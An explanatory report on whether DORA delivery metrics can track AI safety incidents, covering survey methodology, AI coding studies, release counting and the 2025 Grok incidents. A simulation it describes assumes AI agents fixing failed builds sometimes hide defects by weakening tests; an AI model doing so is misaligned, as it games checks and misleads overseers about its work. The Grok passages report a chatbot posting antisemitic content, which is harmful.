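# DORA metrics as indicators of AI incidents, and how targets distort them

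## What the DORA metrics measure and what counts as an AI incident

DORA metrics are five measures of how well a software team delivers changes to its users: how long a change takes to go live, how often the team puts changes live, how many of those changes fail, how fast the team recovers from the failures, and how much of its deploying is unplanned repair. DORA is a research programme on DevOps, the practice of having the people who write software and the people who run it work together. Its name stood for DevOps Research and Assessment, but the programme has officially stopped treating it as an acronym, according to *DORA 2025* by its lead, Nathen Harvey. The programme grew out of industry surveys and joined Google Cloud in 2018. It still surveys software professionals every year, and nearly 5,000 responded for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025).

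Companies that run AI systems also release changes to their users, and some of those changes harm people. Most of these companies are software companies that may already track the DORA metrics, so it would be convenient if these metrics also indicated how often a deployed AI causes harm.

The DORA metrics are unrelated to the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has the same acronym. The Act has applied to more than 20 types of financial entity since 17 January 2025, according to *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, a page from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator. It requires these firms to report major IT incidents to the authorities, so the two DORAs are easy to confuse.

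### The five metrics

A deployment puts a changed version of software into production, the live environment that users access. The table paraphrases the definitions in the programme's current guide, *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey).

| Metric | What it measures | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from the moment a developer commits a change to the shared code until the change runs in production | Throughput |
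| Deployment frequency | Number of deployments in a given period | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time taken to recover from a deployment that failed and needed immediate intervention | Throughput |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback (restoring the previous version) or an urgent fix | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that nobody planned and that an incident in production made necessary | Instability |

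Throughput is how fast changes reach users, and instability is how often they go wrong. (DORA writes "change fail rate" in the guide; "change failure rate" is the older and commoner form.) Two of the five matter most for what follows, and both are simple ratios:

deployment frequency = number of deployments ÷ length of the period

change failure rate = deployments that needed immediate intervention ÷ all deployments

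If one multiplies the two, the number of deployments cancels out and what remains is failed deployments per week or per month.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2024* (2024) also counts changes to configuration as well as code. A change counts as failed only if it causes trouble after it reaches production, where users can run into it. If a test stops a faulty change before then, DORA regards that as the process working.

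A hypothetical team that runs a theatre-ticket website makes 40 deployments in four weeks, or 10 a week. Three cause failures: one breaks the checkout page, one makes search very slow, and one sends every customer the same confirmation twice. The team repairs them in 20, 50 and 110 minutes. Its change failure rate is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%, and its mean recovery time is 60 minutes. Five of the 40 deployments are unplanned repairs, three for the bad deployments and two for older bugs that customers had complained about, so the rework rate is 12.5%. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, would expect more unplanned deployments than outright failures, as in this example. A typical change takes nine hours from commit to production, which is the change lead time.

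The metrics exclude some failures. Suppose that in those four weeks automated tests caught six more faulty changes before they went live, and a power cut at the data centre took the whole site down for six hours. The metrics would exclude the six changes because they never reached a customer, and the power cut because no deployment caused it. The change failure rate also doesn't show how many failures customers experience. If the team doubled its deployments to 20 a week and 7.5% still failed, customers would experience twice as many failures, but the rate would stay the same.

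The fastest group of teams in the 2024 survey, 19% of respondents, deployed several times a day, had a change failure rate of 5% and recovered in under an hour. The slowest quarter deployed between once a month and once every six months, had a change failure rate of 40% and needed between a week and a month to recover. Of the two groups in between, one deployed between daily and weekly and had a change failure rate of 20%, while the other deployed between weekly and monthly and had a rate of 10%. DORA called the faster of these two "high performers" and the slower one "medium", but conceded that there may be no universal answer as to which is better. That ranking is reasonable for a ticket website, but someone ranking teams by the harm their failures do might well have reversed it.

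### How the set changed

The metrics date from a 2014 survey of more than 9,200 people, according to Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014). The researchers wanted to know whether good IT departments make companies successful, so they needed a way to measure IT performance. According to Harvey (2026), in *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*, they started with four variables: deployment frequency, lead time for changes, change failure rate and mean time to recover (MTTR). Change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other three, so they left it out of their first definition of "IT performance". A year later they restored it, grouping it with MTTR under stability, and deployment frequency with lead time under throughput.

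Until 2023, MTTR covered every kind of failure, because DORA's survey asked how long a team generally took to restore service after "a service incident or a defect that impacts users". That year DORA added a narrower question about recovery when service degrades after a change to production and needs a remedy such as a rollback or a patch. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) explains that the old wording did not distinguish a failure caused by a software change from one caused by an earthquake at a data centre. People also disagreed about whether the M in MTTR meant mean or median. DORA called the new measure failed deployment recovery time. The narrower definition excludes the ticket website's six-hour power cut, which lowers its mean time to recover from 135 minutes to 60.

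DORA next changed the metrics in 2024. Change failure rate had never combined cleanly with the other metrics into a single statistical factor, and DORA had long suspected that it was a proxy for rework, because a failed change usually forces the team to ship another one. It therefore asked respondents how many deployments in the previous six months had been unplanned fixes for user-visible bugs. The answers correlated with change failure rate closely enough for the two to form a reliable factor of their own. DORA then grouped recovery time with lead time and deployment frequency under throughput. The CD Foundation (2025), an industry body for software delivery, uses the same grouping.

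These details limit what anyone could learn about AI from the metrics. Since 2023, all the failure measures have been tied to production events that a team's own deployments cause or repair. A problem that has been in a system since launch, or that begins when users find a new way to abuse it, is counted only if someone ships an unplanned fix. Fast recovery now counts as evidence of speed, so only change failure rate and rework rate still describe what goes wrong.

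### What can change in a deployed AI system

On the ticket website a change is mostly a change to code. An AI product has more moving parts, and a company can alter most of them separately:

- The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation.
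- Safety filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests and answers and block some of them.
- Routing rules decide which of several models handles a given request.
- The serving software runs the model on the company's machines, and its settings affect the output too, for example how much randomness goes into the choice of each word.
- Tools are the things the model can operate, such as a search engine, a code runner or a customer's mailbox.

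A release is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour for users. This definition fits DORA's rule about configuration, under which a one-line edit to a system prompt is a deployment, just as a new model is.

DORA's idea of failure fits AI systems less well. When a deployment breaks a website's checkout page, the page returns errors, sales stop and an alarm goes off within minutes. But an edit to a chatbot's system prompt can change the advice it gives every user without producing an error message.

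### Service incidents and safety incidents

The word "incident" covers two different things. A service incident is an event in which an AI service is unavailable, slow or returning errors. A safety incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of a deployed AI system causes harm, or nearly does, even if the service runs normally. For example, if a bad update takes a chatbot offline for an hour, that is a service incident. If an update deploys smoothly but the chatbot then starts encouraging patients to stop taking their medication, and one of them does and ends up in hospital, that is a safety incident, though the company's technical metrics may all look normal.

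The most widely useful definition of harm from AI comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four kinds of harm:

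- injury to people or damage to their health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition is deliberately broad. Malfunction is only one of the three routes to harm, so a system that works as intended can still cause an incident, including through deliberate misuse. For example, if a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters that trick a pensioner out of money, that is an AI incident even though the chatbot did not malfunction. Deaths, serious damage to health and similar harms are classed as serious AI incidents, and Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents may add up to a serious one.

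The OECD distinguishes harm that happened from harm that could have happened. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an AI hazard, and this includes near misses. "Safety incident" is broader in this respect because it also covers near misses. If the patient in the medication example had ignored the chatbot's advice, the OECD would call the event a hazard, but it would still be a safety incident. Perset and Aranda add that hazards can lie in a system's design, training and operating context as well as in the model itself, which is another reason to look at all the parts a company can change.

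Under the OECD's categories, some service failures are also AI incidents. An outage that disables an AI system on which a power grid depends would be one, because it disrupts critical infrastructure. Financial loss counts as harm to property, so on a literal reading an ordinary outage that costs a business customer a day's sales might also qualify. The overlap is limited, however, because most outages annoy people without doing lasting damage, and a chatbot can give dangerous advice while fully online.

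### Two questions

DORA's guide says that its metrics can help a team assess its delivery performance whether it is "building large language models", banking applications or travel systems that run on mainframes. The metrics measure how quickly changes go out and how often the team has to make urgent repairs, not whether people come to harm. DORA's 2024 survey studied outcomes such as burnout, job satisfaction, productivity and profitability. The outcome closest to safety was "product performance", which includes a product's security, usability and speed. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the effects of instability as operational friction, risk to reputation, disrupted revenue and wasted rework, all of which fall on the company that ships the software.

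Most writing about "DORA and AI" is about code that programmers write with AI help, which is a separate topic from AI incidents. The 2024 survey linked such help to worse delivery performance. The 2025 survey linked it to higher throughput, but still to higher instability. These findings concern the use of AI to build any kind of software, including ticket websites. A company could write all its code by hand and still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

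It is unclear whether the DORA metrics can indicate how often AI systems cause incidents after a release. Using them this way requires counting the releases of a system with six kinds of component that can change, learning about the incidents, and identifying which ones a release caused. If change failure rate mostly counts service incidents, it could fall for years while safety incidents rise.

It is also unclear what happens once a bonus or a regulator's verdict depends on the number. DORA's 2023 report quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good ...". DORA's guide warns teams about this, giving the example of an order that every application must deploy several times a day by the end of the year. A team can meet such an order by splitting its work into trivial deployments, but the damage is limited because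 customers will still complain when the checkout page breaks. Safety incidents may be different. A company often learns of one only because a user, an employee or a journalist noticed it and somebody recorded it, so the easiest way to improve the count is to record fewer incidents.

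## How well the metrics hold up in ordinary software

It makes sense to check how well the DORA metrics work for ordinary software, such as a ticket website, before using them to judge a chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from DORA's own annual survey, so the strength of that evidence depends largely on how DORA ran the survey.

### How DORA built its case

Nearly 3,000 people in 104 countries took part in the survey for DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024). DORA advertised it through blog posts, emails and social media, and asked people in the field to pass it on. It also used a recruitment panel to reach groups and industries that these appeals tend to miss. About 36% of respondents worked in technology and 16% in financial services, and the median respondent had 16 years of working experience.

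People who volunteer for a survey about DevOps may well work in better-run teams than people who don't. DORA counters that its respondents resemble those of a 2023 survey of more than 90,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. This gives some reassurance about who the respondents are, but it doesn't show that their teams are typical, because Stack Overflow's respondents volunteered too.

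Respondents answer for the main application or service they work on. DORA's *Survey Questions* gives the exact wording. For lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time, people choose from a few broad bands, such as "between one week and one month". For change failure rate and rework rate, they enter a percentage from 0 to 100. Two of the deployment frequency bands overlap, so a respondent from the ticket website, which deploys about twice per working day, could truthfully tick either "between once per hour and once per day" or "multiple deploys per day". Respondents also say how far they agree that their organisation is profitable, operates efficiently or has a strong position in its market.

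DORA then checks whether answers to related questions rise and fall together closely enough to reflect one underlying quantity, called a factor. For example, it infers burnout from several statements about exhaustion and cynicism. Next it estimates how the factors relate to one another, such as whether people who report better delivery also report a more successful organisation. DORA does both steps with a structural equation model, starting with a simple version and adding complexity only when the data justify it.

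DORA identifies the "elite" and "low" groups with a separate technique, cluster analysis, which puts respondents with similar answers together. DORA doesn't set the boundaries in advance.

Some of DORA's figures look much more exact than the survey answers behind them. DORA reported that in 2024 the elite group recovered from failed deployments 2,293 times faster than the low group, which took between a week and a month. Even if every low-group team had needed a full month, the elite teams would have had to recover in about 19 minutes. No respondent could have reported 19 minutes, because the fastest answer available was "less than one hour". DORA presumably assigned a number to each answer range, and the multiple depends heavily on which numbers it picked.

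### What the survey can show about cause

The survey can show that people who report fast and stable delivery also tend to report a successful employer, but it is much harder to show that the delivery caused the success. A profitable company can afford better tools and more engineers, so success may lead to better delivery, or good management may produce both. The same person also answers all the questions in one sitting, so someone who is happy at work may answer all of them too favorably, including those about the failure rate.

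*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the big industry surveys as cross-sectional, meaning they capture respondents at one moment and don't follow a team as it changes. So they can't show whether a company makes more money a year after one of its teams starts deploying faster.

DORA knows all this but still discusses causes because its readers want to know about them. Its researchers draw a diagram of what they think influences what, and use it to decide which factors to hold constant. This is a respectable method, but the results depend on the diagram being right, and DORA concedes that the estimates change with what goes into the regression. It also can't adjust for influences it never asked about. The researchers joke that studying how one person's use of AI affects a whole organisation's performance sometimes feels like studying the effect of what you had for lunch.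 They advise readers to treat the findings as hypotheses, run their own experiments and expect different results.

That advice seems right. The survey is decent evidence that good software delivery and good business performance are correlated across many kinds of company, but weak evidence of what would happen if a particular company started deploying twice as often.

### Change failure rate on its own

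Of the five metrics, change failure rate is the closest to a measure of harm. It has also given DORA the most trouble, because it fit poorly with the other measures, which led DORA to pair it with rework rate. By 2024 its correlation with the other measures was strong, and a change in how respondents answered the question had improved the fit, but statistical tests still ruled out a single factor. More than half of the teams in that year's data had different levels of throughput and stability.

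This poor fit has some use for somebody interested in harm. Change failure rate doesn't always move in step with speed, so it is worth measuring separately, and deployment frequency and lead time are poor substitutes for it.

The pairing with rework rate is more of a problem. DORA describes the stability factor as the likelihood that deployments unintentionally create immediate extra work, which burdens the team but doesn't necessarily affect users. The factor also rests on only two percentages, both estimated by the same person for the same application, so a pessimistic respondent will probably give high figures for both.

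Change failure rate would overstate some harm and understate or miss other harm if it were used to measure it. A rollback because of a slow search page on the ticket website counts as one failure, and so does a rollback after the site has charged 10,000 customers twice. A deployment that lets customers see each other's home addresses doesn't count at all if nobody notices. DORA's statistical tests can't reveal these errors, because its survey doesn't measure harm.

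### Guesses, logs and scorecards

Derek Jones, who writes the software engineering blog *The Shape of Code*, objects to how DORA arrived at the metrics. He traces them to a 2015 paper by Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble, two of DORA's founders. He likes the paper's opening, which borrows a model from stock-keeping in which a business balances the cost of holding goods against the cost of reordering them. In software, the goods are finished changes that haven't been deployed. The holding cost is the business lost while customers wait, and the reordering cost is the building and testing needed for each deployment. The model therefore implies an ideal batch size somewhere between one change and hundreds.

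Jones complains that DORA never measured either cost in the stock-keeping model. The paper treats deployment frequency as a stand-in for batch size, then switches to ideas from lean manufacturing, in which more frequent is simply better. In the stock-keeping model, a team can deploy too often, because fewer and larger deployments are better when testing each batch properly is slow and expensive.

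Jones also doubts the data. He has asked hundreds of people for figures and found that most don't have any, so he suspects that DORA's respondents guessed. He had seen neither the data nor the questions, though DORA now publishes the questions. He also thinks the top performance levels reflect the business interests of Google, whose customers run large online services that benefit from constant deployment. Other companies, he argues, have good reasons to deploy less. DORA points out that it finds high performers in every industry, but this shows only that companies in every industry can deploy quickly, not that all of them should.

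The best defence of surveys against the objection that respondents guess comes from *DevOps Metrics*, by Forsgren and Mik Kersten, founder of the software company Tasktop. They agree that nobody should rely on a survey for precise figures, but argue that people can generally tell whether they deploy weekly, monthly or yearly, and that a company with good records can easily check the answer. This is convincing for the questions with bands, but less so for change failure rate, where respondents have to give a percentage. Few people could say from memory whether 5% or 10% of their deployments failed.

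Forsgren and Kersten also advise against surveying managers and executives, citing a finding by the analyst firm Forrester that executives overestimate their organisations' maturity. In DORA's 2024 sample, 23% of respondents were managers and another 9% were senior executives.

Programmers misjudge their own work too. Alenezi cites a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools but estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster.

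Companies can take the figures from their own systems instead of surveys, but Forsgren and Kersten warn that this data has gaps too. The records are precise, but they cover only what passes through the tools, and engineers often change a system's configuration or database without using version control, the software that logs changes to code. One fault may also appear as both a customer's support ticket and a programmer's bug report, and a dashboard that doesn't connect the two will count it twice. Forsgren and Kersten therefore recommend using surveys and system data together, since a disagreement between them can expose an error in either, though they add that fear of punishment distorts both.

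Ahmad (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking*, combined surveys with other data sources to estimate the capability of simulated organisations whose true capability was known. The method corrected for persistent bias in the surveys and for overlap between the sources, and its estimates had about 13% less error than a moving average. Its incident forecasts were hardly better, scoring 0.2003 against 0.2005 on a standard scoring rule where lower is better. The result depends on how Ahmad built the simulation, but it suggests that better delivery data may not lead to better incident forecasts.

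Bryan Finster accepts DORA's research but objects to how companies use it. According to DX's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics*, a summary of Finster's paper of the same name, he bought six cases of *Accelerate*, the 2018 book that popularised the metrics, and handed out the copies to executives, pointing them to the page with the four measures. Soon some teams were spending two days a month collecting the numbers, and directors were using them to compare teams. Finster thinks companies should set goals for business outcomes and use the metrics only to find out what to improve.

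RedMonk, which defends DORA and counts Google among its clients, agrees that treating the results as benchmarks "was always a mistake", because the groups only describe one year's respondents and their boundaries move every year. DORA is partly to blame, though. Its 2024 report says that improvement matters more than reaching a particular level, but it also calls the groups "benchmark data" and labels the top one "elite", which makes it hard to keep executives from using them to rank teams.

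### Whether faster teams fail more

DORA's most famous claim is that teams don't have to choose between speed and stability. Harvey says the 2015 research "debunked the myth" of such a trade-off because the best performers did well on both. A plausible explanation is that teams that deploy frequently make small changes, which are easier to test and leave fewer possible causes to check when something breaks.

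The 2024 data only partly support the claim that faster teams are also more stable. Of the two middle groups, the slower one's changes failed half as often. DORA still found that throughput and stability were correlated within all four groups.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing differences between teams with changes within a team. Teams with good automated tests can deploy faster and fail less than teams without them, but a given team might fail more if it sped up and changed nothing else. DORA's survey compares teams with one another, so it supports the claim that speed and stability often occur together, but it doesn't show that a manager can order a team to deploy more often without causing more failures.

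AI coding tools offer something closer to a test, because they let programmers in many companies produce code faster within a short time.

### AI-assisted coding in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 DORA measured how much people relied on AI for tasks such as writing code, explaining it and writing tests. It estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability. The researchers had not expected this, because the same increase was associated with 7.5% better documentation, 3.4% better code and 3.1% faster code review, and in earlier years such improvements had led to better delivery. They hypothesized that AI makes it easy to write a lot of code, so each change gets bigger, and bigger changes are slower and break more often.

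In the 2025 survey, the throughput result reversed but the stability result did not. DORA suggested that teams had adapted for speed, while the systems around them could not yet manage the faster development safely. In a foreword to the 2025 report, Gene Kim, another founder, called the earlier result "the DORA 2024 anomaly".

The 2024 and 2025 effect sizes cannot be compared, so they do not show whether the damage to stability grew or shrank. Harvey told TechTarget that the 2025 analysis used standard deviations, whereas the 2024 analysis used percentages. The reversal on throughput could mean that the tools improved or that people learned to use them. But there may have been little to reverse, because the 2024 estimate was small and DORA had called it only "likely negative".

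The finding on stability is stronger because it pointed the same way in two surveys, though it still rests on what people report. The 2025 pattern fits a trade-off between speed and stability, with more changes going out and more of them going wrong.

Direct measurements are scarce. According to Alenezi, the only published quasi-experiment with all four of the older metrics is by Gunawan and colleagues. After one team adopted AI, its change failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. The study covered only 42 changes over two sprints (short work cycles), so the improvement may amount to one or two fewer failed changes.

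### A simulated delivery team

Because there was so little field data, Alenezi built a simulation. Eight programmers write changes, reviewers check them in order of arrival, automated tests catch some of the defects, and changes that pass go live at the next scheduled deployment. Each run covers a simulated year. Alenezi modelled a low-capability team, with weak tests and few reviewers, and a high-capability team, and separately varied the amount of AI-written code and the use of AI agents that write tests, repair failed builds, help to run deployments and diagnose failures. The table shows the results when each was at 75% of its maximum.

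| Simulated team | Use of AI | Deployments per week | Change failure rate | Failed deployments per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | None | 3.6 | 23.5% | 0.85 |
| Low capability | AI-written code | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.64 |
| Low capability | AI agents | 4.8 | 16.7% | 0.81 |
| High capability | None | 17.8 | 1.8% | 0.31 |
| High capability | AI-written code | 19.5 | 3.2% | 0.63 |
| High capability | AI agents | 23.3 | 1.7% | 0.41 |

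Alenezi set up the two teams so that, without AI, the high-capability team deploys about five times as often as the low-capability team and has a far lower failure rate. But when AI-written code speeds up the high-capability team, its failures per week double. The low-capability team also deploys more often with AI, but this isn't real progress, because its planned deployments stay at 2.5 a week and the entire increase consists of unplanned repairs.

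AI agents cut the low-capability team's change failure rate by almost a third, but its failed deployments per week barely fall. The reason is mostly batch size. Suppose that every change to the ticket website has a 2% chance of breaking something immediately. A deployment that contains *n* changes fails if at least one of them breaks something:

chance that a deployment fails = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each change independently has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a deployment with ten changes has about an 18% chance of failing, and one with five has about a 10% chance. A team that ships the same 100 changes in 20 deployments instead of 10 therefore nearly halves its change failure rate, even though the code is no better and about two deployments fail either way.

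The high-capability team is more worrying. Agents leave its change failure rate practically unchanged, but its failed deployments rise by about a third, from 0.31 to 0.41 a week, and anyone who watched only the rate would miss the increase. Alenezi assumed that an agent repairing a failed build sometimes hides the defect, for example by weakening the test that caught it. A team with strong tests catches many defects, so its agents have many opportunities to hide one.

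In the low-capability team, AI-written code makes lead time longer because the reviewers can't keep up. When AI writes all the code, the average wait for review rises from 2.8 hours to 72 hours.

Alenezi acknowledges that these results follow from assumptions. Nobody has measured the parameters for AI's effects directly, so Alenezi varied them over wide ranges in 600 further draws. The numbers in the table are not forecasts for any real team. The point about batch size, however, is arithmetic and would apply to any team that bundles its changes.

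Alenezi also asked how much data a company would need to detect such effects, using a panel of 5,000 simulated teams that adopted AI at different times or never. It took about 50 teams to detect the effect on stability, and about 400 to detect whether a team's capability altered that effect. A company with six product teams could track its change failure rate for a year and learn very little about whether AI had reduced stability. A regulator comparing a handful of AI companies would have the same difficulty unless it had figures for many teams in each.

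### The end of the annual survey

In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still suggesting things for people to do while they waited for the 2026 survey. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reported in early September 2026 that DORA would run no survey and publish no annual report that year. DORA presented the decision as a move towards interviews and observation, which can keep up with AI better than a yearly questionnaire. Its research programme and community continue.

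Circei calls this a pause. In an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, Riggins, a technology journalist who covered the story for the engineering management publication LeadDev, discussed it as Google's decision to stop running the survey. She doesn't know who could replace such a thorough survey of the industry, but notes that the 2024 and 2025 questions are still public, so companies can ask their own staff.

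Without the survey, a company can still calculate all five metrics, but it can't compare its results with those of thousands of other organisations that answered the same questions in the same period. Circei, whose company Waydev sells software for measuring engineering teams, expects vendors to publish their own benchmarks instead and advises readers to discount what any vendor says, including Waydev. Circei still finds the decision defensible, because an annual report's data were about two years old by the time people stopped citing it.

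DORA last published the four performance levels in 2024, so a company that calls itself "elite" in late 2026 is comparing itself with people who answered a survey two years earlier. In 2025 DORA replaced the levels with seven team profiles, which also cover factors such as burnout and friction. RedMonk expects companies to find the profiles hard to measure for themselves. Some AI companies have also become too fast for the old scale to measure usefully. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to figures that Riggins quotes. A merged change is not yet a deployment, but a company working at that rate could be in the same top category for deployment frequency as the ticket website.

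## Counting releases of an AI system

An AI company needs to count its releases to estimate how many incidents they cause. This is easy for the ticket website, where one deployment system handles and logs nearly every change. A chatbot company can change the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules, serving software and tools separately, so its deployment frequency depends heavily on which of these changes it counts as releases.

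Suppose in one month a company launches a named model, updates it twice without telling anyone, edits the system prompt six times, adjusts its safety filters three times and makes 20 changes to the serving software. The new model reaches 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. One prompt edit makes the chatbot give harmful advice, and the company reverses the edit. Each row of the table adds one kind of change to the count.

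| What the company counts | Releases | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Named models | 1 | 0% |
| Plus unannounced model updates | 3 | 0% |
| Plus system prompt edits | 9 | 11.1% |
| Plus filter changes | 12 | 8.3% |
| Plus serving changes | 32 | 3.1% |
| Plus each rollout stage as a separate release | 34 | 2.9% |

The company could truthfully report any of these rates. The count of 32 is best, assuming all 20 serving changes could alter the system's behaviour for users.

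A staged rollout should count as one release, because every stage deploys the same change, but the company should record how many users had it at each stage. Staging limits the damage from a bad release, but the early stages are slow to reveal rare harms. If a fault harms a user in one of every 100,000 conversations and the chatbot has a million conversations a day, a full launch would produce about ten cases a day. At 1% of users, the company would wait ten days on average for one case.

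Even the date of a release can be unclear. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, points out that the public launch dates of Anthropic's models differ from the dates when its staff could start using them. Willison also says that features of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, go to employees first.

Harvey advises teams to apply the DORA metrics to one application or service at a time. This matters for AI because several products may use the same model. New weights can affect all of them, while a prompt edit may affect only one.

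### The Grok incidents of 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can tag it in a post on the social network X, and it replies in public.

On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One was a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder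 (2025).

The July incident began with an authorised update. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code upstream of the bot, which accidentally restored old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement. Among other things, the instructions told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI then experimented with removing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible.

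That update may not have been the only cause. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI had edited Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on 8 July. In its statement, xAI blamed the code update, and nobody outside the company can easily check whether the weekend edit contributed.

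Neither change was a new model. xAI said the cause in July was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech. The change did not alter the model, but the model still affected the result. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such models first train on unfiltered online data and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. A model with different training might have responded less badly to the same instructions.

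A count of model releases would have missed the causes of both incidents. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, in the same week as the July incident (ITC.ua, 2025), so anyone comparing incident dates with model launches could easily have blamed it by mistake.

Counting prompt edits would have helped in May only if the count came from a record of what was running in production. A company that counts the changes its reviewers approve will miss an edit that bypassed them. Ordinary software has the same problem. LeadDev's *DORA metrics are lying to you and AI is making it worse* (2026) describes an outage that ended within minutes of a rollback, although nobody on the call could explain why. The cause was another team's deployment of a "dark" service, which that team had insisted could not be responsible.

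After the May incident, xAI posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so outsiders can count edits to those files. Counting them would not necessarily have revealed the July change, because the old instructions came in through other code.

### Changes that nobody announces

Outsiders can detect some changes by testing a model repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this for 189 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests for a model. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody changes anything, so the researchers compared averages and looked for shifts too large to be chance.

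The study found 37 suspected changes. The rate was 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, a company that hosts models, and 0.8 at Chutes, which had the most endpoints in the study. These rates are low by DORA's standards, but providers typically offer such endpoints as fixed versions, so customers might reasonably expect no changes.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but it needs the probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provide them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a method that needs only the model's answers. They look for prompts where two possible first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which one it picks. They tested this on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

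These methods can undercount releases because they can't detect a prompt that a company uses only in its own app, and they may miss a separate filter that never reacts to the test prompt. They can also overcount, since a new graphics chip can register as a change even if no user would notice the difference. The tests also don't show whether the model has become more dangerous.

Serving changes do belong in the count, though. The 2026 paper cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The bugs went undetected for weeks, and a count of only new models and prompt edits would have missed them.

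### Why merged code is a poor substitute

A company that doesn't log its releases properly may be tempted to use a number it already has, such as its count of merges, which add finished changes to the shared code. Anthropic (2026) reported that it replaced Git, the standard system for tracking code, with its own system, Scion, because its merges rose from about 2,500 a day to more than 30,000.

Willison added the launch dates of Anthropic's models to the company's chart. Anthropic launched 11 named models on nine dates from January to September, and on the busiest day, 9 September, it had 30,401 merges. The true number of releases is between the number of launches and the number of merges, but neither is much help in estimating it.

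A merged change may wait to go live with hundreds of others or never reach users. Most merges cannot affect what Claude tells anyone. For example, Anthropic's repository supplies code for research jobs, and a change to a research script doesn't alter a chatbot's answers. The growth in merges also seems to reflect how fast the company can produce code, as Anthropic says that removing any bottleneck immediately leads to more code.

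Using merges as the denominator would make the failure rate almost meaningless. Suppose three releases a month cause incidents. At 2,500 merges a day, or 75,000 in a 30-day month, the failure rate would be 0.004%. At 30,000 merges a day it would be 0.0003%, a twelvefold improvement with the same number of incidents.

### A formula for incidents

Even a perfect count of releases would explain only some incidents. Others come from problems that have been there since launch, from misuse, or from rare bad answers that a model gives without anybody having changed it. The number of these depends mainly on exposure, meaning the amount of use during which an incident could occur. For a chatbot, exposure could be the number of conversations, for an AI agent its hours of work, and for a self-driving car the miles driven. A simple formula combines the two sources:

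incidents per month = releases × failure probability per release + background rate × exposure

Here a "failure" is a release that causes one incident. Suppose a chatbot has four releases a month, each with a 10% chance of causing an incident. That gives an average of 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 incidents a month. The chatbot also has 100 million conversations a month, with a background rate of 0.02 incidents per million, which adds 2 more. Releases therefore account for a sixth of the total of 2.4. These invented numbers help show which changes the DORA metrics would pick up.

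| Scenario | Releases | Change failure rate | Incidents from releases | Background incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Each release split into two halves | 8 | 5% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Better testing halves the risk | 4 | 5% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Use doubles | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
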